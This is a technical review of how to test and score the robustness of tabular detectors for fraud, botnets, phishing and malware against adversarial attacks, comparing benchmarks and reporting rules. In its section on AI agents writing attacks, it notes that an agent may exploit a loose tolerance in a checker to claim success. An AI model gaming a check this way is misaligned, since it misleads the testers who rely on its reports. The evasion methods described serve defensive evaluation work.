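| Honest | 0 | 1 | refuses | 2.3 | accepts |
| Income greatly overstated | 2.5 | 1 | approves | 3.8 | refuses |
| Income slightly overstated | 0.6 | 1 | approves | 1.2 | accepts |

The detector stops the clumsy fraud, but the careful fraud looks more ordinary than the honest application did. This can happen whenever the attacker's target class is also the more common one, because moving towards it often makes a row more typical.

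For a detector with usable gradients, the adaptive attack maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, s(x′) − t) − Σ penalty(x′, ω).

If λ is too small, the attack fools the classifier with rows that the detector rejects. If it is too large, the search finds ordinary rows that the classifier still gets right. To address this, the tester can treat the detector's cut-off as another constraint in the method of Nishad and colleagues, which adjusts such weights during the search and lets the user make some constraints stricter than others. With a genetic search, the tester can add max(0, s(x′) − t) to the penalty score. If the detector's score is based on nearest neighbours, the attack can get gradients by keeping the same neighbours for a few steps before looking them up again.

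Legitimate rows are a useful starting point because the detector already accepts most of them. The tester can copy the changeable values from a legitimate row into the malicious row, recompute the dependent features and continue the search from there. If this succeeds where the combined objective failed, the objective's weights were probably poorly chosen.

False rejections are a severe problem when the class to be detected is rare. CTU has about 55,000 test rows, of which 0.74 per cent, or roughly 400, are botnet traffic. A detector that rejects 1 per cent of the legitimate rows would reject about 550, which is more than the total number of botnet rows. The developer could instead lower the classifier's own cut-off and accept the same number of false alarms. A fair test compares the detector with this simpler change at an equal number of false alarms, using an adaptive attack on each.

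### Scores that additions cannot lower

A monotone classifier's score never falls when a feature increases, so such classifiers are a natural defence against malware authors who add code to their programs. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives two conditions that together are sufficient for robustness.

1. The additions lower no feature, so φ(z′) ≥ φ(z) in every column.
2. The score s is monotone, so s(φ(z′)) ≥ s(φ(z)).

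If the original file scored above the alarm cut-off, the altered one does too. The proof doesn't assume a perturbation budget, and it holds against an attacker who knows everything about the model.

The first condition fails for many familiar features. The 2025 paper points out that histograms are typically not monotone. Doubling a program's size can halve the share of its bytes with a given value, even if none of those bytes is removed. Averages have the same problem. Suppose a botnet operator opens 100 extra connections of 100 bytes each, which changes (connections, bytes per connection, total bytes) from (100, 500, 50,000) to (200, 300, 60,000). The operator only added traffic, but bytes per connection fell, so a monotone detector that uses this feature may give a lower score.

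A developer can drop or transform such columns. The 2025 paper proposes ERDALT, a framework that learns the transformation together with the monotone classifier. The paper also proves that, with suitable processing of the features, every robust classifier can be interpreted as a monotone one. Alternatively, a developer can keep only features that are hard for the attacker to modify, such as the conserved features of malicious PDFs, and use any classifier on them.

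### The cost in accuracy

A monotone detector does not let harmless content lower an app's score, since an attacker could add such content. If a harmless app has every recorded feature of a malicious one, it must score at least as high, so no cut-off can flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, found that this limits detection for 32 per cent of Android malware when the detector records 10,000 features, and for 3 per cent when it reads every feature string.

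They also cite a loss of about 13 per cent in detection rate from an early monotone malware detector by Incer and colleagues (2018). Their own comparison used 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker used the white-box method of Pierazzi and colleagues and could copy up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. The F1 score in the table combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

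| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | Attack success, ordinary | F1, monotone | Attack success, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 100.0 | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 100.0 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| MalSets and its ordinary version | 48.1 | 96.5 | 38.4 | 0.0 |

MalSets, proposed by Herzog and colleagues, uses a text encoder to turn each feature string into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, it keeps only the largest value across the app's features, then adds these maxima with non-negative weights. An extra feature can therefore raise the total but never lower it. Ordinary detectors instead add up positive and negative evidence. If one suspicious feature contributes +3 and each harmless one −0.4, eight harmless additions outweigh the suspicious feature.

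The zeros in the last column can be misleading, because the success rate covers only malware that the detector caught before the attack. A detector that catches almost nothing can therefore get a perfect score, even though most malware gets past it unmodified. The tester should also report the share of all malware that the detector catches under attack.

Monotone detectors lose part of their advantage over ordinary ones once analysts start labelling attacked apps. When Herzog and colleagues included these apps in the monthly updates, the attack's success rate against the ordinary version of MalSets fell to 24.5 per cent, and that version's F1 was 36.7, close to the monotone version's 38.4. The gap widened to 8 points when the attacker kept adding code until the app was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling.

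### Testing a monotone detector

More searching for harmful additions tells a tester little if the detector really is monotone. For MalSets, the effect on the score of adding a piece of code o to an app S is

Σ wⱼ · max(0, rⱼ(o) − rⱼ(S)),

where rⱼ is the j-th maximum and wⱼ its weight. No term can be negative, so even a white-box attacker has nothing useful to choose.

The first step is to check the whole system for monotonicity by adding features to real files and looking for any fall in the score. Constraining only part of the model isn't enough. When Herzog and colleagues made just the last layer of DeepDrebin non-negative, F1 fell to 17.5 and the white-box attack still succeeded every time. Limits in the feature extractor can also break monotonicity. Some apps in their data had more than 36,000 feature strings. If a deployed system reads only the first 10,000, an attacker can add enough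 harmless strings to push the suspicious ones past the limit.

The tester should then attack with changes that the guarantee does not cover, such as removing suspicious features, obfuscating them or replacing one string with another. Herzog and colleagues consider removal and obfuscation feasible but exclude them from their threat model. For MalSets, a suitable adaptive attack would rename whatever the malware author controls, such as web addresses and component names, searching for names that lower the score without breaking the program. On network data, trimming messages to 440 bytes lowers the total byte count, so a monotone score offers no guarantee against it.

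Monotone detectors also remain vulnerable to data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. An attacker can easily cause false alarms by planting a suspicious feature in a legitimate file, because no harmless content can offset it.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Writing a separate attack for every defence takes expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents could write such attacks. One agent broke 75 per cent of the defences written as homework-style exercises but only 13 per cent of the real ones. A stronger language model broke 54 per cent of the exercises and 21 per cent of the real defences, so success on the exercises did not predict which system would do better on real defences.

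Those results date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so they probably understate what a current agent can do. An agent is already useful as an extra attacker, because the tester can check its successes automatically. The tester gives it the defence's code, the constraint checker and the budget, then runs every row it returns through the complete system. The tester still needs to inspect the successes, since an agent may exploit a loose tolerance in the checker, for example by returning an instalment that is wrong by slightly less than the checker allows. If the agent finds nothing, the tester should still write an attack by hand.

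## Scoring, reporting and the proposed standards

After running the attacks, the evaluator has to score the results, and the rules for counting successful attacks can change the score by more than many defences do.

### Counting only valid successes

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 940 of 1,000 phishing URLs. An attack changes its prediction on 700 of those 940, but only 100 of the altered rows satisfy the domain constraints. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid output as a failed attack when they score CAA, which combines a gradient method with a genetic search. Under that rule, the detector keeps 840 correct rows, a robust accuracy of 84 per cent. A second attack changes the prediction on 650 of the 940, and all 650 altered rows are valid. This leaves 290 correct rows, a robust accuracy of 29 per cent.

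| Counting rule | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every changed prediction is a success | 24.0% | 29.0% |
| Only valid changes are successes | 84.0% | 29.0% |
| Only valid changes, as a share of the 940 rows | 89.4% | 30.9% |

If every changed prediction counted, the first attack would look stronger, although it found less than a sixth as many valid examples.

The last two rows of the table differ only in the denominator. In their benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues do not attack rows that the model already gets wrong, but they count those rows as errors in the total, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. A developer who divides by only the 940 correctly classified rows gets a higher figure, and the gap grows as the model gets worse. For a model that recognises only 156 of 1,000 bad loans and still recognises 121 of them under attack, the two figures are 12 and 78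 per cent.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks on 11 tabular datasets and reports an attack success rate. As written, the formula gives the share of all rows that the model misclassifies after the attack, with no check of feature relations. Rows that the model already got wrong therefore count as successes. The benchmark's logistic regression is 63.7 per cent accurate on Higgs, a physics dataset, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 36.3 per cent. Readers would need the altered rows to convert such a rate into constrained robust accuracy.

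When invalid outputs count as failed attacks, an attack that crashes, times out or never satisfies the constraints raises the defence's score. Evaluators should therefore publish the separate counts of changed predictions, valid rows and valid successes, not only keep them in their own records.

### How precise the score is

Simonetto and colleagues report each robust accuracy as an average over five random seeds, with a standard deviation usually below one percentage point. The clean accuracies all have a standard deviation of zero, which would be very unlikely if the team had retrained the models, so the seeds probably varied only the attack. The small deviations show that CAA gives repeatable results on a given model, but not that retraining the same design would produce an equally robust one, which matters when the claim is about a training method.

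The number of attacked rows also limits precision. With 1,000 rows and a robust accuracy of 90 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ±1.9 points. The benchmark's botnet results are consistent with a test set containing 407 botnet rows, in which case each row changes the score by about a quarter of a point. On the loan data, the adversarially trained STG recognised 15.6 per cent of the rows chosen for attack but 17.2 per cent of the bad loans in the full test set, which suggests that the team attacked only a sample. A report should state the sample's size and how the evaluator drew it.

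Attacking two models on the same rows allows a more precise comparison, because the evaluator can count the rows on which only one model failed. Publishing the result for every row lets evaluators compare later models in the same way.

### Models that flag nearly everything

When the test covers only the critical class, robust accuracy is recall (the share of that class that the model catches) measured under attack. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* states this equivalence explicitly. A well-known weakness of recall is that a model that labels every address as phishing scores 100 per cent, and no attack can lower that score.

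Of the 270 models whose robustness Simonetto and colleagues list in their appendix, 17 have a robust accuracy of exactly 100 per cent, and all 17 flag about 99 per cent or more of the legitimate rows. The team left collapsed models out of its main figures, identifying them by a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of zero. The MCC measures the agreement between predicted and true labels, and is zero when the predictions are unrelated to the true labels.

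An MCC cut-off of zero excludes only models that fail completely. TabNet, trained adversarially on the URL data, passes with an MCC of 0.495. On phishing addresses, its clean accuracy is 99.5 per cent and its robust accuracy is 91.8 per cent, the highest robust accuracy of the five designs trained this way on real data alone. But its precision, the share of flagged addresses that are phishing, is only 0.626.

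The evaluator can recover the false-alarm rate F, the share of legitimate inputs that the model flags, from published figures. If π is the share of critical rows in the test set, then

F = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × π / (1 − π).

Half of the URL test rows are phishing, so the last factor is 1. TabNet's recall on the full test set is 0.994, which gives F = 0.994 × 0.374 / 0.626 = 0.594. The model therefore flags about 59 per cent of legitimate addresses as phishing. The next table gives F for all five designs, in per cent.

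| URL model | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 4.5 | 59.4 | 91.8 | 32.4 |
| STG | 9.5 | 21.8 | 90.0 | 68.2 |
| VIME | 7.1 | 8.5 | 69.8 | 61.3 |
| TabTransformer | 5.7 | 7.9 | 56.7 | 48.8 |
| RLN | 5.5 | 8.6 | 56.2 | 47.6 |

The two models with the highest robust accuracy also have by far the most false alarms. VIME's robust accuracy is 20 points lower than STG's, but it flags legitimate addresses at well under half the rate. The last column is a quick screen, since it is zero for a model that flags everything and for one that flags nothing. TabNet ranks first on robust accuracy but last on this measure. The measure is only a screen because it gives a percentage point of missed phishing the same weight as a point of false alarms, which few operators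 would accept.

Fewer than half of real web addresses are phishing, so the balanced test set also doesn't show how many false alarms a user would see. Suppose a mail filter checks 100,000 addresses, of which 100 are phishing. The STG with ordinary training would catch about 93 of the 100 and flag about 9,450 legitimate addresses. After adversarial training, it would catch 94 and flag about 21,800. Precision would be below 1 per cent in both cases, although the published precisions are 0.908 and 0.812. The false-alarm rate is the better figure to report because it doesn't depend on the proportion of addresses that are phishing.

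The same problem affects loans, where a false alarm means refusing someone who would have repaid. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy on the loan data from 7.9 to 70.3 per cent, but it also raised the share of good loans rejected from about 38 to 45 per cent. Most of the gain in robustness must be real, since it is much larger than the change in rejections, but a lender would want to know how many more good loans the model rejects.

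### A leaderboard example

The benchmark's public leaderboard is an example of ranking by robust accuracy alone. Simonetto and colleagues include a screenshot from June 2024 that lists the STG models for botnet detection, sorted by robust accuracy under the constrained attack. An adversarially trained model with synthetic data from TVAE is first, with 98.3 per cent. A model with ordinary training and no synthetic data has 95.3 per cent, level with three others shown below the top three.

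| | Top-ranked model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 98.3% | 95.3% |
| Botnet rows caught, of 407 | 400 | 388 |
| Precision | 0.013 | 0.982 |
| Legitimate rows flagged | about 31,100 | 7 |
| MCC | 0.07 | 0.97 |

The top-ranked model catches 12 more botnet rows but raises about 31,000 more false alarms. It flags 57 per cent of legitimate traffic, so no network could use it, yet anyone who downloads the first model on the list will get it. The leaderboard does show precision and MCC in neighbouring columns, so a careful reader can notice the problem.

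The AUC would not have revealed the problem either, because it does not depend on the cut-off. It is 0.981 for the top-ranked model and 0.988 for the ordinary one. These similar values suggest that the top-ranked model might be usable with a different cut-off.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate before comparing

A fair comparison gives every model the same false-alarm rate and then measures robust accuracy.

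1. Choose the rate from the number of alarms that the operator can handle. On a network with a million legitimate connections a day, 1 per cent means 10,000 alarms, so the evaluator might choose 0.01 per cent.
2. Take legitimate rows that played no part in training or in the final test, and score them with each model. Set each model's cut-off so that the chosen share of these rows lies above it.
3. Run the attack again on every model with its new cut-off. Reusing old adversarial examples would be misleading. If an attack stopped as soon as the phishing score fell below 0.5, many of its examples will have scores just under that value, and a cut-off of 0.3 would catch them even though a little more searching might bring them below 0.3.
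4. Measure the false-alarm rate on the test set, since it will differ slightly from the one chosen, and report it with the clean and robust accuracy.
5. Repeat at two or three other rates. One model may be better at 0.1 per cent and another at 5 per cent.

The number of legitimate rows limits how low a false-alarm rate the evaluator can check. With 1,400 legitimate rows, a rate of 1 per cent is 14 rows, and the true rate could easily be between 0.5 and 1.6 per cent. Some models also give the same score to many rows, which leaves no cut-off at exactly the chosen rate. The evaluator should then report the nearest rates on either side.

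No one has published such a comparison for the benchmark's models, so it is still unclear whether STG or VIME ranks higher on the URL data. The benchmark's developers have released the trained models, so adjusting the cut-offs would require new attacks but no retraining.

### CAA and the leaderboards

Several groups have proposed standards that settle some of these choices in advance. In the simplest proposal, Simonetto and colleagues argue that CAA and its gradient component, CAPGD, "should become the minimal test for any new defense" for tabular models. They attack correctly classified rows of the critical class within an L2 distance of 0.5 and count only valid examples as successes. The evaluator still chooses the constraints, the false-alarm rate and any attack tailored to the defence.

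TabularBench, a benchmark from the same group, supplies the missing materials: five datasets with written constraints, a checker that accepts a stated tolerance, a collection of trained models, and code that loads a model and returns its clean and robust accuracy. Developers can submit new models and defences. A later paper, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, reuses the trained models and three of the datasets, so readers can trace its STG results to a particular choice of training data.

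Users still have to record exactly which version they ran. One code example in the benchmark paper loads the loan data as "lcld_v2_iid" and another as "lcld_time", which suggests a random split and a split by date. The appendix labels its phishing data "ISCX-URL2016", but the text describes and cites a different dataset, by Hannousse and Yahiouche. A checksum would identify the exact data file used.

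Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge the benchmark's main limits. The study uses only L2 distance, two-class problems, and defences based on adversarial training and added data. They justify the last limit by describing adversarial training as the only reliable defence and every other kind as proven ineffective against an attacker who knows about it. That claim is too strong, because certified defences and monotone classifiers have proofs that hold against a fully informed attacker, within the stated set of changes. A leaderboard that excludes these defences can't show whether they are worth the loss in accuracy.

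TabularBench is modelled on RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020. RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks, at fixed budgets on shared datasets. It accepts only defences on which AutoAttack is likely to work. A model must generally have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. The maintainers also accept stronger results from attacks designed for a particular entry and lower its score to match. Both rules are worth copying for tabular data, but the first would need changing because a genetic search can attack tree ensembles even though they have no gradients.

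### Benchmarks that compare attacks

The proposals above hold the attack constant and compare defences, whereas *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks. The researchers ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks against image models and ranked the attacks by how small a change each needed. They found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results. Evaluators should therefore report the software version as well as the name of the attack.

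The first proposed rule is a common limit on queries. Each forward pass, which computes a prediction, counts as one query, and so does each backward pass, which computes a gradient. Limiting iterations instead would favour attacks that do more computation per iteration. Among tabular attacks, CAPGD's short run uses about 40 queries, while MOEVA, the genetic part of CAA, uses about 10,000. A limit of 10,000 queries for both would let CAPGD run 250 times as long.

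The second rule replaces a single budget with a curve. Let ρ(ε) be robust accuracy at budget ε. The curve begins at clean accuracy when ε is zero and falls as the budget grows. Cinà and colleagues build a best combined attack by taking, for each input, the smallest successful change that any tested attack found. They then compare the area A under one attack's curve with the area A\* under the combined curve:

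optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A\*),

where ρ₀ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attack succeeds on every input. (Their printed formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ₀. That would be zero, and their explanation makes clear that they mean clean accuracy.)

For example, suppose clean accuracy is 90 per cent and the combined attack reduces it linearly to zero at a budget of 1. The area A\* is then 0.45. If another attack reduces accuracy linearly to only 30 per cent at the same budget, its area is 0.60 and its optimality is (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.45), or 0.67. A score of 1 means that the attack did as well as all the others combined, but a better attack could still exist.

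To use this measure with domain constraints, the evaluator should record an input's smallest change as infinite when an attack finds no valid example for it. On data with many fixed features, every attack may fail on some inputs at any budget. In that case ε₀ doesn't exist, so the evaluator has to choose and report an upper limit.

AttackBench also wraps the target model in a program that counts queries and keeps the best adversarial example seen at any point, even if the attack later loses it. Keeping that example would fix a fault in MOEVA described earlier. A version for tabular data would keep the best valid example.

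He et al. compare attacks on tabular data by how often they succeed and how noticeable their changes are, using four measures.

- Proximity is the L2 distance between the original and altered rows.
- Sparsity is the number or share of features that changed.
- Deviation is the share of altered rows that are outliers by Mahalanobis distance.
- Sensitivity adds up the changes after dividing each by the feature's standard deviation, so that a change to a feature that rarely varies counts for more.

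They rate DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, as the best of the five attacks at balancing success and concealment. The fixed-budget attacks FGSM, BIM and PGD often succeeded but made conspicuous changes, and on census data nearly all of their altered rows were outliers.

The harmonic mean that He and colleagues use to combine the four measures can hide poor results. They use it because low values pull it down strongly, and they expect this to expose a deficiency in any single measure. But a low value in their score means a well-hidden change, so one good measure can mask several bad ones. For example, an attack with values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 has a harmonic mean of 0.04, close to perfect, although three of its four measures are poor. Reporting the four measures separately avoids this.

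Some published distances also don't fit the stated budget. In the comparison, PGD and FGSM could change each feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by at most 0.3. One dataset, phoneme, has five features, so no altered row could be more than 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67, from the original. But the average distances include 1.27 for PGD and 1.05 for FGSM. Either these runs used a larger budget than the stated one, or the attacks exceeded the stated budget. An evaluator can detect this by measuring the distance on every finished row with code separate from the attack.

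The benchmark is still useful for choosing measures of concealment. It can't test defences under domain constraints, because it uses no defended models and doesn't check whether the altered rows obey feature relations.

### Checklists and taxonomies

A checklist sets out what the evaluator should examine but doesn't prescribe a particular attack. The best known is in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019). Evaluators who follow it state a precise threat model, run an adaptive attack, report clean accuracy and all attack settings, and release their code. They also plot attack success against budget and run basic checks, such as whether a larger budget makes the attack more successful.

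The checklist focuses mainly on images but transfers well to tabular data. For that use, it needs added questions about the source of the constraints, the tolerance used to check them, the number of invalid outputs and the false-alarm rate. Following a checklist doesn't guarantee a good evaluation, since an adaptive attack can still be too weak, as Tramèr and colleagues showed.

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese et al., 2021) describes an attacker by their access to five things: the training data, the feature set, the detection model, the detector's responses, and the traffic or features to be manipulated. For the last, an evaluator must state whether the attacker changes real packets or only feature values. This guidance is the most specific about feasibility, but it doesn't provide an attack, a scoring rule or a leaderboard.

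*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) covers the scoring problem more directly. It lists ten common mistakes in security research, including unsuitable performance measures, an unsuitable threat model and the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a detector without considering how rare attacks are. The botnet model with 31,100 false alarms is an example of that fallacy.

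The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It gives common names for attacks and mitigations, and classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. The tests discussed here concern what it calls evasion attacks, which happen after training, rather than poisoning attacks on the training data. Using these terms helps a security team compare reports. But the document is voluntary guidance on terminology and sets no pass mark, so a reader would learn little about a model's robustness from a claim that it was "tested according to NIST".

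| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CAA as a minimum test | attack, distance, counting of invalid rows | false alarms, attacks tailored to a defence |
| TabularBench | the above, plus datasets, constraints and trained models | certified and rejection defences, ranking at equal false-alarm rates |
| AutoAttack and RobustBench | attack, budgets, image data, eligible defences | feature relations |
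| Carlini and colleagues' checklist | what to examine and disclose | a particular attack, constraints on tables |
| AttackBench | query limit, whole range of budgets | tabular data, ranking of defences |
| TabAttackBench | datasets, measures of concealment | feature relations, defended models |
| Guidance for intrusion detection | description of the attacker's access | attack, numerical score |
| NIST taxonomy | terminology | test procedure, threshold |

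No proposal covers everything, but several can be combined. An evaluator can describe the attacker in NIST's terms, add the five kinds of access for network data, run CAA with TabularBench's counting rule, and use the checklist to look for mistakes. Of the gaps in the table, the false-alarm rate is the easiest to fill.

### Objections to a fixed attack

A defence can perform well under a fixed attack without being robust, especially if its developer tuned it against that attack, as happened with the foundation model hardened against CAPGD. If CAA becomes the standard, developers will harden their models against it, and CAA results will become less informative.

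Fixed attack settings can also fail on a new kind of model. He and colleagues found that BIM, a basic gradient attack, became less successful against a transformer as the attack's budget grew. On one dataset its success rate fell from 100 to about 40 per cent. Reducing the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the iterations from 10 to 20 prevented the drop. An evaluator who kept the default settings would have credited the transformer with robustness it didn't have.

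The main reply is that a shared attack is supposed to be a minimum. A low score under CAA is conclusive, because each success is a valid example that anyone can check, while a high score only means that the defence is worth testing further. A shared attack also stops developers from choosing a weak attack, which Croce and Hein's retests showed to be a problem with images.

This reply is convincing for a test that weeds out bad defences, but much weaker for a leaderboard, because people reading a ranking are likely to treat the minimum as the final answer. RobustBench's practice of accepting stronger attacks is the best available correction. It would be easy to apply to tabular data, because checking a submitted adversarial example takes only the constraint checker, a distance calculation and one prediction. A leaderboard could then show each model's worst known result and the date of the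 last attempt to find a worse one.

Adding a second standard attack would also help. The obvious candidate is CaFA, which mines its constraints from data, but *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* did not use it because the mining program can't handle as many constraints as the paper's datasets have. A simpler option is to attack with adversarial examples made on a different model, which needs no new software.

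### Objections to a single distance

The other common objection is to measuring every change by L2 distance with a budget of 0.5. That distance treats changes that are easy for an attacker to make the same as changes that are hard to make, and it does little to show whether a person would notice them. For this reason, *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), an earlier study that used the same four measures as TabAttackBench, treated concealment as a separate question from success when it tested attacks on five datasets.

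Simonetto and colleagues reply that nobody has compared the alternatives with each other or with human judgement, so there is no clear reason to prefer one. They add that their software supports other distances. The genetic search can use any distance, even one without gradients, but the gradient attack needs a new projection written for each one.

The lack of human tests is a fair defence of L2 as one measure of concealment. It doesn't answer the objection about cost, because an attacker's expenses can be estimated without asking whether anyone would notice the change. For fraud, a budget in money is usually more meaningful than any norm. The reply also doesn't justify using a single budget, since nobody has shown that 0.5 means the same for a loan with 28 features as for a program with 24,222.

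A workable compromise is to keep L2 at 0.5 so that results remain comparable, and to add a curve over several budgets and one measure that suits the application. That measure could be the cost of the changes for loans, or the number of extra connections for botnet traffic.

### A one-page report

The report below covers the adversarially trained STG on the URL data, using results published by Simonetto and colleagues. The false-alarm rates come from the calculation above. Missing information appears as "not stated" or "not measured", because readers need to see the gaps as much as the scores.

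| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | STG network that flags phishing addresses, adversarially trained on real data only |
| Data | 11,430 addresses, half of them phishing; 25% kept for testing |
| Attacker's goal | make a phishing address pass as legitimate |
| Attacker's knowledge | full access to the model and the constraints |
| Features the attacker can't change | not listed in the description of the dataset |
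| Constraints | 14 relations, of which 7 are linear and 7 have the form "if … then"; all unaltered rows satisfy them |
| Budget | L2 distance of 0.5 |
| Attack used in training | not stated, nor its budget |
| Attack used in the test | CAA, with 10 gradient iterations and 100 generations of 100 new rows |
| Number of rows attacked | not stated |
| Clean accuracy on phishing | 94.3% |
| Robust accuracy, invalid outputs counted as failures | 90.0%, standard deviation 0.1 points over five seeds |
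| Robust accuracy under an attack that ignores constraints | 90.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate addresses | 21.8%, against 9.5% with ordinary training |
| Robust accuracy at an equal false-alarm rate | not measured |
| Other budgets and longer attacks | tested; results published as graphs |
| Variation between training runs | not measured |
| Attack designed for this model | none |
| Attack on real web pages | none |
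| Availability | code, data and trained model are public |
| Conclusion | Withstands the standard attack on most phishing rows, but more than doubles false alarms. Reset the cut-off and repeat the attack before choosing it over another model. |
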